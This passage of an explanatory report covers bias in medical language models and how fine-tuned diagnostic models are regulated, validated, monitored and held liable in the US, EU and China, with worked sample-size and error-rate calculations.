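*Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) looked for such gaps in a BERT model trained further on MIMIC-III notes. The study compared the model's results on more than 50 prediction tasks, including the detection of acute and chronic diseases, by gender, ethnicity, language and type of insurance. Many of the differences were statistically significant, and they often favoured the majority group. The study also found serious shortcomings in a technique meant to make the model discard information about a patient's group. The model is old and small, but the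 data come from the same Boston hospital as the MIMIC-IV records that researchers still use to train and test medical models.

Training text can also be wrong about a group of people. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested four general chatbots on discredited beliefs, such as that doctors should adjust estimates of kidney function for a patient's race. All four repeated some of them. Those models are out of date, but the textbooks and papers that taught them such beliefs are still in circulation. A developer who turns an older textbook into question-answer pairs would teach the tuned model the same mistakes, and checking its answers against the textbook would not catch them.

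The most direct remedy is to add data from the missing groups, but this data is often unavailable to a single hospital, such as the one that supplied SpAD-LLM's patient records. Repeating the few available records gives a group more weight in the loss, but adds no new information and makes those records easier to memorise.

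## What must be shown before such a model is used for diagnosis?

The legal requirements for doctors to use a tuned model on patients depend on what the software does, who reads its output and who made it. In the United States, a model that reads only text and suggests diagnoses to doctors may need no approval, so a careful hospital also has to collect its own evidence.

### When American law treats the software as a device

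The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress took some software for health professionals out of the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on where the line falls. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart recording.
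- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results, written reports and guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing held that March, two officials worked through examples:

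| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Gives a doctor a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, or a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable | The FDA does not enforce the device rules |
| Reaches a definitive diagnosis from scans or heart recordings | Device |
| Detects a possible stroke or sepsis from patient information and alerts staff | Device |
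| Calculates an insulin dose for a diabetic patient to take | Device |

A hospital that used MedGemma 1.5 to read CT scans would therefore be using a medical device, while one that gave it only the radiologist's written report might not be. Urgency matters too, because a doctor with minutes to act cannot check the software's reasons. The FDA also treats a ranked list as support for the doctor's judgement but a single diagnosis as a directive, which it overlooks only when no other answer is clinically appropriate. But in an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list.

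The hardest condition for a tuned model to meet is probably that doctors can independently review the basis for its suggestions. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used, and that the output point out missing information about the patient. A retrieval system can show the guideline passage behind a suggestion, but a tuned model draws on its weights, and its reasoning steps may only justify an answer it has already reached. A hospital that starts from MedGemma also cannot describe all the training data, because Google has not released a list. At the briefing, an FDA official said that software with a language model may still qualify if it gives doctors enough information to review the basis for its suggestions.

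Advice to patients falls outside the exemption because Congress limited it to recommendations for health professionals, who have the training to check them. The same tuned model could therefore be exempt in software for doctors but count as a device in a patient app, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk patient software. Bean and colleagues found that people picked out a model's correct suggestions hardly better than chance, which supports the distinction between patients and health professionals.

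### The European Union and China

The EU has no comparable exemption for software that advises doctors. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require a certificate from a notified body, an independent assessor authorised by a member state.

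An AI product that must be assessed by a notified body under the device rules is also high-risk under the AI Act. Its provider must manage risks, check the training data for errors and bias, keep technical records and logs, give users clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and show suitable accuracy and security. The notified body examines these points together with the device requirements, so the manufacturer goes through one procedure. For a tuned model, checking the training data may be the hardest requirement to meet, because doctors have reviewed so little of the reasoning that teacher models write.

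These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them so that companies would have the technical standards first. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already covers. National Law Review places medical devices in the second group. The device rules apply in the meantime. A model already on the market in August 2028 will be subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and a later round of tuning could be such a change.

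China makes a distinction similar to the American one. Under its device regulator's 2021 classification guidance, software counts as a medical device if its core function is to process data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose. Software that works from patients' complaints or the written conclusions of test reports does not, so a text-only diagnostic model would not be regulated as a device. A model that reads scans and advises on diagnosis falls into class III, the strictest, if its method has no established record. Separate 2022 rules for online medical care forbid using AI software to replace doctors or to generate prescriptions automatically.

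### Does a hospital that tunes a model become its manufacturer?

In the EU, a hospital that fine-tunes an open model for diagnosis is making a medical device, but the Medical Device Regulation lets it do so without a notified body if the model is for its own use. The hospital must still meet the general safety requirements, run a quality management system, document the design, publish a declaration and review its experience with the device. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, which becomes harder as companies certify more products. The exemption ends if the hospital passes the model to another legal entity, even free of charge. The AI Act's high-risk duties also seem not to apply under this exemption, because the high-risk category depends on an outside assessment.

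The American answer is less clear. If the tuned model meets all four conditions for exempt software, nobody counts as a device manufacturer. If it doesn't, the hospital might turn to a federal rule, published in eCFR, the online edition of US regulations. The rule frees doctors and other licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers when they make or alter devices "solely for use in their practice". According to Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, registration leads to many other FDA requirements, so the exemption affects more than registration. But the rule refers to practitioners, not hospital companies, and its wording would not cover a hospital that shared its model with others.

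The FDA has acted against doctors who used modified lasers for eye surgery or assembled unapproved lasers from parts, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2011). Lasers differ greatly from language models, but these cases show that treating their own patients does not always protect doctors from FDA action. The developer of the base model is unlikely to be responsible for evaluating the product instead. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's recent proposals would have the device manufacturer evaluate the finished product, not the general model inside it.

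### Does retuning need a new assessment?

In the United States, the manufacturer of a cleared device normally has to go back to the FDA before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retuning can change answers on subjects that the new data never mention, so it could easily qualify. The manufacturer can avoid repeated reviews by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the parts of a plan, which for a tuned diagnostic model might read:

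1. **The planned changes.** Every six months, the developer retunes the same base model, with the same settings, on newly confirmed cases.
2. **The method.** The developer tests each version on a fixed set of cases and releases it only if accuracy falls by no more than two points for any group of diseases.
3. **The impact.** New facts could disturb old ones, so the test set includes common diseases that the new cases do not cover.

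A plan this narrow would probably not cover a switch to a newer base model, which is the change most likely to raise accuracy.

The AI Act has a similar mechanism. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the first assessment do not count as substantial. A hospital that buys a certified system and substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties. A hospital using the in-house exemption has no outside assessor, so it must judge for itself whether a new version is safe.

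### The hospital's own past cases

In August 2026, the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* set out possible stages of evidence, including tests on past cases, silent use alongside normal care, and prospective studies, followed by monitoring after release. The paper has no legal force. It drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. A hospital can follow these stages in the same order now, whether or not its software counts as a medical device.

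Imagine a clinic that sees 1,000 adults a year with unexplained, long-standing breathlessness. It tunes an open model on its records up to 2024 to list up to five possible diagnoses, then tests it on its 2025 patients. The clinic also tests the untuned base model and a frontier model, and writes down the pass marks before seeing any results. The tuned model's list includes the right diagnosis for 84% of patients, compared with 78% for the base model.

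The average says little about rare, dangerous diseases. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 patients had lung cancer, and the model listed it for all of them. When a test finds no errors, a simple rule gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases

Even if the model misses none of 40 lung cancers, it could still have a miss rate of about 7%. To show a miss rate below 1%, the clinic needs 300 patients with lung cancer and no misses. That is more than seven years of its own cases, so it would have to use records from other hospitals.

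The model should go no further if it does no better than its base model, or does clearly worse for one group of patients. The same applies if it lists lung cancer for nearly everyone, which would catch every case but send hundreds of healthy people for scans. It also applies if tuning has made the model answer requests that the base model refused, which the clinic would have to test separately.

### A silent run beside normal care

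In a silent run, the model receives each new patient's record as it arrives, but the doctors treating the patient don't see its output. The clinic later compares its lists with the final diagnoses. Over three months and 250 patients, the imagined model's top-5 accuracy falls from 84% to 71%, too large a drop to be chance. The clinic finds that many of the past records included letters written after a specialist had made the diagnosis, so part of the earlier accuracy came from records that already gave the answer.

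That would stop the project until the clinic had removed the later letters from its training and test data. The new version has different weights, so the clinic has to repeat the test on past cases before another silent run. This time the model scores 82% on past cases and 80% on new ones, and the clinic can go on.

The clinic also needs to decide beforehand what to do if the silent model lists a cancer that the doctors have missed. A doctor outside the treating team could review the disagreements each week and contact the treating doctor if a patient seems to be in danger.

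### A trial with patients

Only a trial can show what doctors do with the list. The FDA has suggested that some devices would not need a trial, but several experiments have found that people using a model do worse than the model alone. The clinic therefore randomly gives half of its doctors access to the list. Assigning doctors rather than patients prevents a doctor from applying an idea from the list to a patient in the comparison group.

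Suppose that doctors working alone reach the right diagnosis within 60 days for 70% of patients, and the clinic hopes for 75% with the model. The number of patients it needs is:

patients per group = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.70 and p₂ is 0.75, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. The formula gives about 1,250 patients per group. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, which can easily raise the number to 1,850 per group. The clinic would need almost four years to recruit 3,700 patients, so it should look for partner hospitals. In the EU, however, sharing the model with them would end the in-house exemption.

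An independent committee should be able to stop the trial early if doctors using the model miss more cancers, or order many more scans without finding more disease. The project should also end if the trial finds no benefit, because the model would add cost and a new source of error.

### Monitoring, with a rule for withdrawal

After release, the clinic has to notice when the model gets worse, perhaps because a new guideline has changed the right answer or a laboratory has started reporting results in different units. Suppose 2% of the lists contained a serious error during the trial. Outside doctors review 200 cases each quarter, so the clinic expects them to find about four serious errors. It switches the model off if they find ten or more, which would happen in fewer than one in 100 quarters if the true error rate were still 2%.

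If the rate rose to 5%, however, the rule would have only about a 54% chance of triggering in a given quarter and about a 79% chance within two quarters. In those six months, the model would make about 25 serious errors among 500 patients instead of the expected ten. The clinic therefore also needs a faster rule, such as suspending the model after any error that seriously harms a patient, and a named person with the authority to suspend it. Doctors need enough practice without the model to keep diagnosing patients when it is off.

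These delays bear on the FDA's question, in its discussion paper, of whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues strongly for the exchange, on the grounds that a study before release tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics advises device makers, so it has an interest in cheaper approval. Monitoring catches problems that no earlier study could, but only after patients have been exposed, and slowly if the clinic is small.

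### What hospitals have done so far

Few clinical uses of tuned models are documented, and few of those have published results. NYU Langone ran one of the clearest silent tests, though of a forecast rather than a diagnosis. Its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2023 that they had trained a small language model, NYUTron, on the hospitals' own notes and tuned it to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. On about 29,000 discharges in early 2022, the model flagged 82% of the patients who returned, but only about one in five of the patients it flagged came back.

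In February 2025 Beijing Children's Hospital introduced an "AI paediatrician", developed with Baichuan and trained on the hospital's patient records and its specialists' experience. Chinese media reported that its advice on an eight-year-old boy closely matched that of a panel of experts, but one publicised case is almost no evidence of accuracy.

The best evidence from routine care concerns a general model, GPT-4o. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, compared almost 40,000 visits in 2025 and found that clinicians who had its help made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Patients' reports of feeling better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

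Few products that use language models have gone through the FDA. Innolitics describes one clearance, in December 2025, of a narrow tool made by UpDoc. In that tool, a language model conducts the conversation and a fixed protocol makes the decisions. MedTech Dive, however, writes that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both could be right if the tool is not yet on sale.

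### Who answers for a mistake

A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion remains responsible for the diagnosis under malpractice law. The American exemption reinforces this because it covers only software that the doctor does not primarily rely on. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, doctors' and hospitals' organisations have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. By the same argument, a hospital that tunes its own model would be responsible for it, since the hospital chose the data and ran the tests.

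The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not prove negligence. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service can count as its manufacturer, so a hospital could be liable for a model it has tuned.

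In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over its advertising, in one of the few enforcement actions involving generative AI in hospitals. The company's software summarised patient records for at least four major hospitals in the state. Pieces had advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 outputs, a figure the state alleged was probably inaccurate. It denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain to customers how it calculates such measures. By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucination to support that claim with 95% confidence.
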